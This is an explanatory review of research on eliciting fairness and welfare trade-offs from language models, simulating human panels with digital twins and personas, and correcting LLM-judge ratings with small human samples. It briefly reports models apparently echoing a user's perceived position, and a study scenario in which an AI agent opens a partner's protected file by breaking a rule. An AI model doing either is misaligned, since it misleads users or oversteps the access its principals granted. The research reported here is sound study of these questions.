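### Finding a rule with about ten questions

A rule can also be inferred from a series of choices. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, developed a method for doing this with few questions. They assume that a decision-maker combines the harms to different groups into one number and prefers the outcome where it is lowest:

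combined harm = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … )^(1/p)

Here s is the harm to a group, w is the group's known weight, and p is unknown. If p is 1, the combined harm is the ordinary weighted average, so only the total matters. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and when p is infinite, only that group counts.

Suppose two equal groups would suffer harms of 10 each under one plan, or 14 and 0 under another. The second plan has the lower average harm, but its worst-off group suffers more. The two combined harms are equal when p is about 2.1, so anyone who chooses the first plan must have a higher p. The next question might then offer 10 and 10 against 12 and 0, where the combined harms are equal when p is about 3.8. Each answer rules out some of the remaining possible values of p.

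Becquey and colleagues ran 100 of these searches from each end of the range on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The searches took ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. But in a disaster-relief scenario, searches starting at p = 1 ended near 1 for all four models, while those starting at infinity tended to end at much higher values. The same model could therefore look utilitarian or egalitarian depending on which questions came first.

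Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sticking to a position the user seemed to hold. Whatever the cause, the method always produces a value of p, even if the answers don't follow any single rule. Running the search from both ends is an easy way to detect this problem. A researcher who had used only one starting point would have reported a precise but meaningless number. Becquey and colleagues propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken the effect of the starting point.

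The results also can't be compared directly with the clinic study, because the method covers only rules between adding harms and maximin, which excludes multiplying benefits. Economists use a similar scale for benefits, on which 1 means adding, 0 means multiplying and minus infinity means maximin. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), researchers placed MBA students on this scale by having them decide between other people, so self-interest did not affect the answers. Asking models and people the same questions of this kind would show whether they follow similar rules.

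### Newer models

Newer models can reason about agreements when told to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, gave four models cases in which breaking a rule would sometimes benefit everyone. In one, an AI agent has to decide whether to open an unreachable research partner's protected file. Models told to simulate a negotiation between those affected gave nearly perfect answers. With a minimal prompt, they did noticeably worse on the cases where a good agreement required breaking the rule. But the researchers wrote the correct answers, so the study shows that the models can follow a contractualist procedure and doesn't test whether they agree with a human panel.

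Newer models often produce unequal results when they choose their own balance between efficiency and fairness. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assign tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. The researchers measured efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness by how evenly the tasks were spread. They conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian preference, which grew when they limited the length of the models' answers.

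Poor allocation could explain much of this. A simple program that favoured the most productive recipients reached an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 70. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting reached 44 with a fairness score of 0.42, while a program that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest reached 39 with a fairness score of 0.96. GPT-5 gave up most of the available equality for very little extra efficiency, which a competent utilitarian would be unlikely to do. When Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency, 15 of the 20 models scored below random assignment.

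Unlike this test, *EconEvals* (2025) checks whether a model has the skill to achieve each goal it must balance. The model assigns workers to tasks and weighs a company's revenue against equal pay, without being told how much each matters. In separate runs, it is asked to pursue only one goal. If it can achieve equal pay when asked to but chooses revenue when free to decide, the choice reflects a preference rather than a lack of skill.

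*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) statistically separates a model's preferences from the habits that distort its choices by estimating both together. The preferences are the weight it gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The habits include planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move and acting at random. The paper applies this method to three games about shared resources and to 15 standard tests of preferences. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. A model that picks the same compromise as people on a questionnaire may therefore still act on different priorities when it has something at stake.

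## Simulating a whole panel, with its disagreements

A model that always picked the most popular compromise would still leave out the people who preferred another one, as GPT-4 left out the minority in the clinic study who favoured the largest total. Those people were not necessarily wrong. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that two bargainers who both want a fair agreement can fail to reach one because they hold different but equally defensible standards of fairness. In one of their examples, two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

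Bach has the higher total (5 points against 4), but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player (2 points against 1). The Nash product is highest for a third agreement, in which the players toss a coin and both follow the result. On average the coin gives them 3 and 1.5 points, a product of 4.5, while either concert on its own gives a product of 4. All three standards are impartial, but a different agreement comes first under each. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to protect the worse-off side, the first agent will hold out for Bach and the second for Stravinsky, and both will get nothing.

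Some positions are still indefensible. No impartial standard ranks payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10, for example. But where reasonable standards conflict, as Stastny and colleagues think they do in climate negotiations, a negotiator needs to know how many people hold each one. If half of a panel rates the Bach agreement 7 out of 7 for fairness and the other half rates it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it 4. A single synthetic rater would probably also give one number, which would hide the split.

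Researchers have tried to restore the spread of human ratings with persona prompting. The prompt describes a person, the model answers as that person might, and the researcher repeats this with hundreds of descriptions. The simplest descriptions contain only facts such as age, sex and political views. A digital twin uses a long record of one real person, so researchers can check its answers against that person's own.

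### Two large tests of digital twins

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans, based on a two-hour interview with each. An AI interviewer asked about their life stories and views on current issues, and each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, went into the model's prompt. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey questions, the personality test and the games.

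*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used survey records instead. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans spent almost two and a half hours answering questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each participant's twin received most of these answers and predicted the rest, which came from classic experiments on judgment and a survey about prices. Participants answered those questions twice.

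| | Interview twins (Park and colleagues) | Survey twins (Toubia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Twin's accuracy | 68.85% | 71.72% |
| Accuracy of the person's own repeated answers | 81.25% | 81.72% |
| First figure divided by the second | 85% | 88% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 27.03% | 59.17% |
| Share of the distance from guessing to self-consistency | 77% | 56% |

The widely quoted figures of 85% and 88% are therefore the twins' scores divided by people's consistency with themselves. Before this division, the interview twins gave the same survey answer as their person about 69% of the time. The division is reasonable because a twin shouldn't lose points when someone changes their mind. But it makes the results look closer to perfect than they are, especially for the survey twins, whose scores include partial credit for near misses. Random guessing on the survey twins' questions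 would score 72% after the same division.

Self-consistency is not a true upper limit on accuracy either. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80% of the time. Their answers on two occasions match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. A twin could therefore score above 100% when its accuracy is divided by the person's self-consistency.

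The economic games are the part of these tests closest to bargaining. The interview twins' choices correlated at 0.66 with participants', but their average error was not significantly different from that of twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology. A later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, found the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 for interview twins, 0.27 for demographic twins, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21, so better predictions were possible. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the twins maximising their earnings more than people do.

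Toubia and colleagues put participants' choices in the ultimatum, trust and dictator games into the twins' prompts, so they report no predictions for these games. The human choices still show how much variety a simulated panel would need. In the dictator game, people gave away 39% of the money on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

### Predicting who disagrees

A twin can be fairly accurate just by answering as most people do. To test whether twins also capture how individuals differ, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited Toubia's participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including fairness, politics and hiring by algorithm.

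| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |

Random guessing scored 0.629 for accuracy, so most of the model's score could be reached without any information about the person. The correlations are more informative. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. Park and colleagues had calculated theirs across questions for each person. That kind of correlation is high even if the twin only reproduces which questions tend to get high answers, which is one reason Park and colleagues' figures look so much better.

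Noise in people's answers explains only a small part of why the correlations are low. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used the repeated answers in Toubia's data to measure this noise. They subtracted the average answer to each question and found that 61% of the remaining variation was stable from one occasion to the next. A perfect prediction of the stable part would correlate with people's answers at √0.61 = 0.78. The twins explained 5.3% of the variation, a correlation of 0.23.

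In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using simulated individuals, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The average can't replace a panel, because finding it requires asking people first. But the result shows that the simulations' accuracy came mostly from reproducing typical answers. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier papers that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none had tested whether predicting the average for everyone was more accurate.

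Most of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions. A general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6 percentage points of the variation, and question-specific differences for 55. In bargaining, someone might be strict about bluffing but relaxed about extreme opening offers, and a description of their personality would do little to predict either. The survey records contained more predictive information than the twins used. A standard regression explained 15% of the variation from the same records, although it could also learn from other participants' answers to the same question.

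*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Toubia's data and found an even weaker link. The median correlation between people and their twins was 0.028, after allowing for the average difference between experimental conditions. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave almost no information about which people departed from them.

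A simulated panel may not need to predict each person's answers correctly, but it does need the right amount of disagreement. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly reassigning a set of simulated answers to different people leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If 30% of the simulated twins and 30% of the people they represent reject a settlement as unfair, a mediator learns how contested it is even if the wrong twins rejected it.

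### Simulated groups that agree too much

In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues found that the typical spread of simulated answers was between half and two-thirds of the human spread in three of their four collections, and about equal to it in the fourth, a political survey.

When a model's answers vary too little, they can almost entirely miss a view that many people hold. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% refused, compared with 4% of their language-model twins.

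Richer persona descriptions help, but not reliably. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with a survey. On one environmental question, 68% of the survey respondents chose the same answer. All of the simulated citizens chose it when the prompt said only that they were Korean, and 90% did when it contained a full persona. On a more divisive question, simulations with full personas ordered pairs of demographic groups correctly in 10 of 22 comparisons, about as often as chance would.

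A simulated group can also misrepresent how its members differ. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes earlier research in which models portrayed groups as outsiders see them and made their members too alike. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that even detailed twins rely on group membership. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detailed twins' answers differed on average by 0.13 from those of twins given only demographic facts, and by 0.25 from those of the people they represented.

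The later version of Park and colleagues' study reached a more favourable result. Detailed twins, built from both interviews and surveys, matched their person's answers 73% of the time and matched a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Demographic twins matched their person less often (61%) than they matched that simulation (75%). The detailed twins' answers had 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% for demographic twins. But the detailed twins' attitudes were still too closely correlated with ideology (0.38 on average, compared with 0.26 among people).

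The two studies used different models, but the difference in their questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring answers to another four in ten. The questions in Peng and colleagues' new studies were often less closely related to the twins' records, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better on them than GPT-4.1. A twin built from a long interview about someone's life may therefore predict their opinion of taxes quite well but predict poorly whether they would call a particular seller stubborn.

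Moral judgments can be especially uniform. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes, and asked for ratings of 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. They measured variety by the effective number of answers in use:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

Here each p is the share of personas that chose one of the five answers. The result is 5 if all answers are equally common and 1 if all personas agree. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average was 1.20, about what a scenario would score if 91% of personas gave one answer and 9% another. In 17 scenarios, all of its personas gave the same answer. Assigned political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral ratings, so the personas did not divide along political lines.

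Another model in the test scored 4.27, but without human answers to the same scenarios, we can't tell which model had the right amount of variety. Xiao and colleagues did have human answers to a personality questionnaire. On it, most models' personas clustered more tightly than people did, and adding more personas barely helped. The models that followed their persona descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated them. Personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, while psychologists already consider a difference of two huge.

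*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports that personas can answer personality questions plausibly while their behaviour lacks human variation. A persona that describes itself as stubborn might not bargain stubbornly.

The best evidence on fairness itself comes from the pirates' treasure study, in which Han and colleagues found that models agreed with people most when a pirate's share was very small or very large, where people also agreed most with one another. Assigning personas to the models did not change the overall pattern. Some people accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the human judgments, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer. By contrast, in one of Ahn and colleagues' collections, fine-tuning raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level but made the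 model worse at predicting question-specific differences between people.

### GPT-5.4 and the choice between two lives

A model that follows the majority can still predict an individual's choices better than another individual does. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of fictional life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and varied in details such as income and age at death. The participants made nearly 30,000 choices. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before any of the human results were public.

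Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the direct answers predicted a person's choice about as well as the average of three or four other people would, and the reasoned answers about as well as the average of five.

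GPT-5.4 had the advantage of being more consistent than people. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49, while GPT-5.4's repeated choices correlated at 0.83 to 0.88. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated this noise from real disagreement with a simple model in which people follow their true preference most of the time and otherwise choose at random. If they choose at random 30% of the time, two choices by the same person correlate at 0.7² = 0.49, as observed. Choices by two different people correlate at only 0.22, and the gap reflects real disagreement. The estimates imply that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other.

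GPT-5.4 picked the majority's true preference in an estimated 86% of pairs of lives when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, with margins of error above 20 percentage points. A model that always picked the majority's preference would still be wrong about the fifth of people who preferred the other life. Telling the model a respondent's age, gender and family situation, and their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money and risk, did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

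The results are impressive for questions about typical preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated the income value of each story's other features, and the values from GPT-5.4's direct choices accounted for 84% of the variation in the human values. The direct choices also valued a longer life and avoiding hardship at work within 50% of the human figures. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at these trade-offs, with errors of 50% to 150%. However, the order of the stories biased the direct choices five times as strongly as it biased people's, and in the opposite direction.

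### How a pooled label can favour the model

A model that consistently answers near the middle of opinion can also look as good as a person on the items that people dispute. Suppose six readers rate the bicycle seller's stubbornness as 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6, and their median, 4, is used as the pooled label. A model that answers 4 gets a perfect score, although no reader gave that answer and the readers split into a low group and a high group.

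He and colleagues examined this problem in software tasks. In one task, six people rated 400 notes by programmers, on a scale from 0 to 4, for how well each explained the reason for a code change. The researchers selected the half of the notes whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement.

| Comparison on the disputed notes | Agreement |
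|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.63 |
| Each person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's lead of 0.24 over a person in the first two rows is inflated, because only GPT-4 was scored against a pooled target. The third row, the matched human baseline, scores each person against nearly the same target as GPT-4. The lead then shrinks to 0.06, which could be due to chance. Over all 400 notes, people were slightly ahead, at 0.78 against 0.75. In a comparison without pooling, GPT-4 kept a small lead on the disputed notes, where its agreement with individual people was 0.07 higher than their agreement with one another.

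Choosing items because people disagreed about them creates a second distortion, which the matched baseline doesn't remove. Any one of the original raters is likely to be far from the others on these items, because their ratings were used to choose them, while a new rater's were not. In another task, three people rated how well short summaries described pieces of code. On the summaries they disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, depending on the programming language, while the matched human baseline was about zero.

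He and colleagues tested whether a human newcomer would have the same advantage. They set aside one of the three raters, used the other two to select the disputed summaries, and then scored the third rater as if that person were the model. The third rater beat the baseline by 0.48 in one language and 0.39 in the other, while GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. The model's apparent superiority was therefore not evidence that it judged disputed summaries better than a person would.

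The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges across the three tasks. On the disputed notes, they scored 0.50 to 0.56, below the matched baseline of 0.57. All the material was about code, so these effects may be larger or smaller for negotiations, but any study that pools ratings and then looks at the disputed cases can produce both distortions.

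Even a fair baseline treats one pooled answer as the target. He and colleagues also propose a summary score that compares the model with individual raters and gives more weight to items on which people agree. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, which makes sense if the disagreement is noise. But in the choice between Bach and Stravinsky, those ratings could come from people who each applied a different defensible standard, and the score would discard the case a mediator most needs to understand. He and colleagues recommend reporting disputed items separately and keeping people involved in judging them.

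## Correcting synthetic ratings with a small human sample

A researcher who can't afford human ratings of every transcript can have people rate a small calibration sample that the model also rates. The researcher compares the two sets of ratings to estimate how far off the model is on average, then removes that error from the overall result.

Hullman and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of checking a model against people once and then trusting it in related studies. They accept a one-off check for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run with people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

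### Why one check is not enough

Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. The two figures may come from different models. If one model had both rates, a significant effect from it would be almost no evidence that people show the effect, because it would produce them about equally often whether or not people did.

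The models also exaggerated the size of effects. Their answers often vary less than people's, as they did for digital twins, which makes even small differences look significant.

A model's labels can bias an estimate even when most of them match the human labels. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model gave the human label 90% of the time. When the researchers used its labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researcher wants to compare.

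GPT-4's scores had this problem in *SOTOPIA-π*. GPT-4 overrated the fully trained agent by more than twice as much as it overrated the GPT-4 agent, so each agent's score needed its own correction. Subtracting the average error from both scores would have left the gap between them far too small.

A one-off check may also overstate the model's accuracy if the experiment was in its training data. Hullman and colleagues note that in a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one had tested the models on new scenarios.

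### The correction step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version of the correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older method from survey research. The average human rating equals the average model rating plus the average difference between the two (human minus model). The model can produce the ratings for the first part at little expense, so people are needed only to estimate the second.

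Suppose a model rates the stubbornness of sellers in 2,000 transcripts, and both the model and a human panel rate another 100.

1. The model's average over the 2,000 transcripts is 4.6.
2. On the other 100, the panel's average is 3.9 and the model's is 4.5, so the average human-minus-model difference is −0.6.
3. The corrected average is 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0.

The same calculation can be written as 3.9 + (4.6 − 4.5). This form starts from the human average and adjusts for the sample. The model gave the 100 sellers slightly lower scores than the other 2,000, which suggests the 100 were a little less stubborn than usual.

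If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the uncorrected average of 4.6 has a margin of error of only 0.04. That margin accounts for chance in which transcripts were sampled but not for the model's bias, so the average is probably wrong by more than half a point.

The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but it depends on how researchers choose the calibration sample. They must draw it at random from the same collection as the other transcripts. Otherwise the model's average error on the sample may differ from its error on the rest. Researchers picked most of the 20 human-rated trials of deceptive bargaining agents because models disagreed on them, so those trials would not qualify. If researchers want to oversample difficult cases, they can give each transcript a known chance of selection and weight the differences accordingly.

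The model and prompt must also stay the same throughout. Researchers can't use the calibration transcripts to improve the prompt or pick the best judge, because the model would then look more accurate on those transcripts than on the others.

The correction improves the average rating but doesn't remove the model's mistakes about particular sellers. It therefore suits a study that compares average stubbornness across markets, but it won't fix a proxy reward, which has to be accurate for each negotiation.

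### How many human ratings the model is worth

The gain depends on the correlation r between the model's and the panel's ratings of single transcripts. Let both sets of ratings have a variance of 1, with n transcripts in the calibration sample and N others. The human average alone has a variance of 1/n. The human-minus-model differences have a variance of 2 − 2r, so the corrected average has a variance of

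(2 − 2r)/n + 1/N

With a correlation of 0.3, the differences have a variance of 1.4, so they are noisier than the human ratings. The corrected average then has a variance of 0.0145, compared with 0.0100 for the 100 human ratings alone, so adding 2,000 model ratings makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the correction helps only if the correlation is above about 0.53.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the model's contribution a weight, λ:

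human average + λ × (model's average on the N − model's average on the n)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The variance is now

1/n − 2λr/n + λ²(1/n + 1/N)

which is smallest when λ = r/(1 + n/N). Substituting this value gives

variance = (1/n) × (1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

The multiplier in the last bracket stays the same when the two sets of ratings have different variances, but the best weight changes. Dividing 100 by this multiplier gives the number of human ratings that would be equally precise on their own.

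| Correlation on single transcripts | Best weight | Human ratings it would take, best weight | Human ratings it would take, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 101 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 109 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 131 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 188 | 154 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 438 | 400 |

Added to 100 human ratings, the 2,000 model ratings are worth 88 more human ratings if the correlation is 0.7, and nine more if it is 0.3. Having the model rate more transcripts hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the totals only from 188 to 196 and from 109 to 110. When model ratings are this plentiful, the number of human ratings needed falls by a fraction of about r², according to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026). A correlation of 0.7 therefore saves about half of them.

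The ratings from Contreras's judges correlated with people's ratings at 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. In a study of this size, combining the judges' ratings with 100 human ratings would give about the same precision as 152 human ratings alone for guardedness and 102 for deference.

Published gains have been small too. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Broska and colleagues, who combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. The formula gives this gain for a correlation of about 0.35. Another team gained up to 14% on two social surveys. Gains may be larger for rating transcripts, because the rater can read what happened and doesn't have to guess a stranger's opinions.

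Even the weighted version can do worse than people alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but this assumes a large human sample. In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the calibration sample, and errors in the weight add noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the cost exactly. For normally distributed ratings and an unlimited supply of model ratings, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds

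1/√(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.10 for 100 human-rated transcripts and 0.24 for 20. Mani and colleagues found that using the same human ratings to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. Splitting the sample avoids this problem but raises the thresholds to 0.14 and 0.35. At 0.14, Contreras's judges of deference would then be about as likely to hurt as to help.

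Hullman and colleagues caution that by the time researchers have enough human ratings to estimate the model's error well, those ratings may already answer their question. The correction is most useful when human ratings are expensive, the model predicts them fairly well, and the effect is too small to detect from human ratings alone.

*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) refines the method by using the probability a model gives to each possible answer instead of a single prediction. This could help with disputed transcripts, where a model may give similar probabilities to ratings of 3 and 6.

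### A test for replacing a human annotator

Some researchers need usable ratings of individual transcripts, which the correction can't provide. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model may replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, check whether the model's rating or that annotator's is closer to the ratings of the others. A tie counts for both.
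2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract a margin from the annotator's share, because people cost more. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. If the model's share is significantly higher than what remains, the model beats that annotator.
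5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues' test compares the model with individual people on equal terms, as He and colleagues' matched baseline does, and adds a rule for deciding whether the model passes. They tried six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, summaries and images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

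Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin. With margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every collection, and with margins below 0.05, nearly all failed. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, so readers need to know the margin to interpret a pass.

The test can also give misleading results when most ratings are the same. When annotators rated whether summaries were factually consistent, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed because it also gave mostly top scores, although its correlation with people across all the summary ratings was only 0.12. A model that almost never reported a breach of social norms could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare ratings.

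A model can also pass with a large bias. Suppose three readers rate each seller. One rating is always two points below their average, one is at the average and one is two points above it, and which reader gives which rating varies at random. A model that always rates one point above the average is closer to the other two readers than either extreme reader is, and loses only to the middle reader. It therefore beats each reader about two-thirds of the time and passes easily. Its average over 2,000 transcripts would still be one point too high, so a study of averages needs the correction even after a pass.

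*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. This version repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 collections, but no model passed on a collection about persuasion.

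One collection of images had known correct answers against which to check the test's verdicts. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. No such check exists for stubbornness, and the test can't detect errors that models and people share.

Passing the test also means little when human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Contreras's deference ratings would probably not meet that threshold, because the average of about three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.20, which implies that two people's ratings correlated at about 0.08.

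### What the human average leaves undecided

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' average or majority answer, so a model that sided with a well-reasoned minority would do worse. Omar and colleagues found a related problem in ratings of chatbot safety. Four models passed with all the annotators pooled, but three of them failed when tested on agreement among Latino annotators separately.

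Besides testing each group, researchers can correct statistics other than the average. The method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also works for percentages and medians, so a researcher could estimate what share of people would call a settlement unfair. This would reveal a split like the one over the Bach agreement, which an average hides.

The researcher still has to decide whose ratings to correct towards. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, a model agreed with experts far better than with crowd workers. In a study with 100 summaries rated by humans and 2,000 rated only by that model, the model's ratings would be worth about 40 extra expert ratings and practically no extra crowd ratings. Correcting towards either group would be statistically sound, but the resulting averages could differ.

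More data can't settle which average is the right one, or whether fairness is a matter of averages at all. If a panel prefers equal shares and a mediator thinks the larger total is fairer, even perfectly corrected ratings would show the mediator only how many people disagree. The mediator would need another reason to defer to them, such as an argument about what fairness requires or an agreement between the parties to accept the judgment of outsiders. For a bargaining agent that works for one user, the panel may be the wrong authority.
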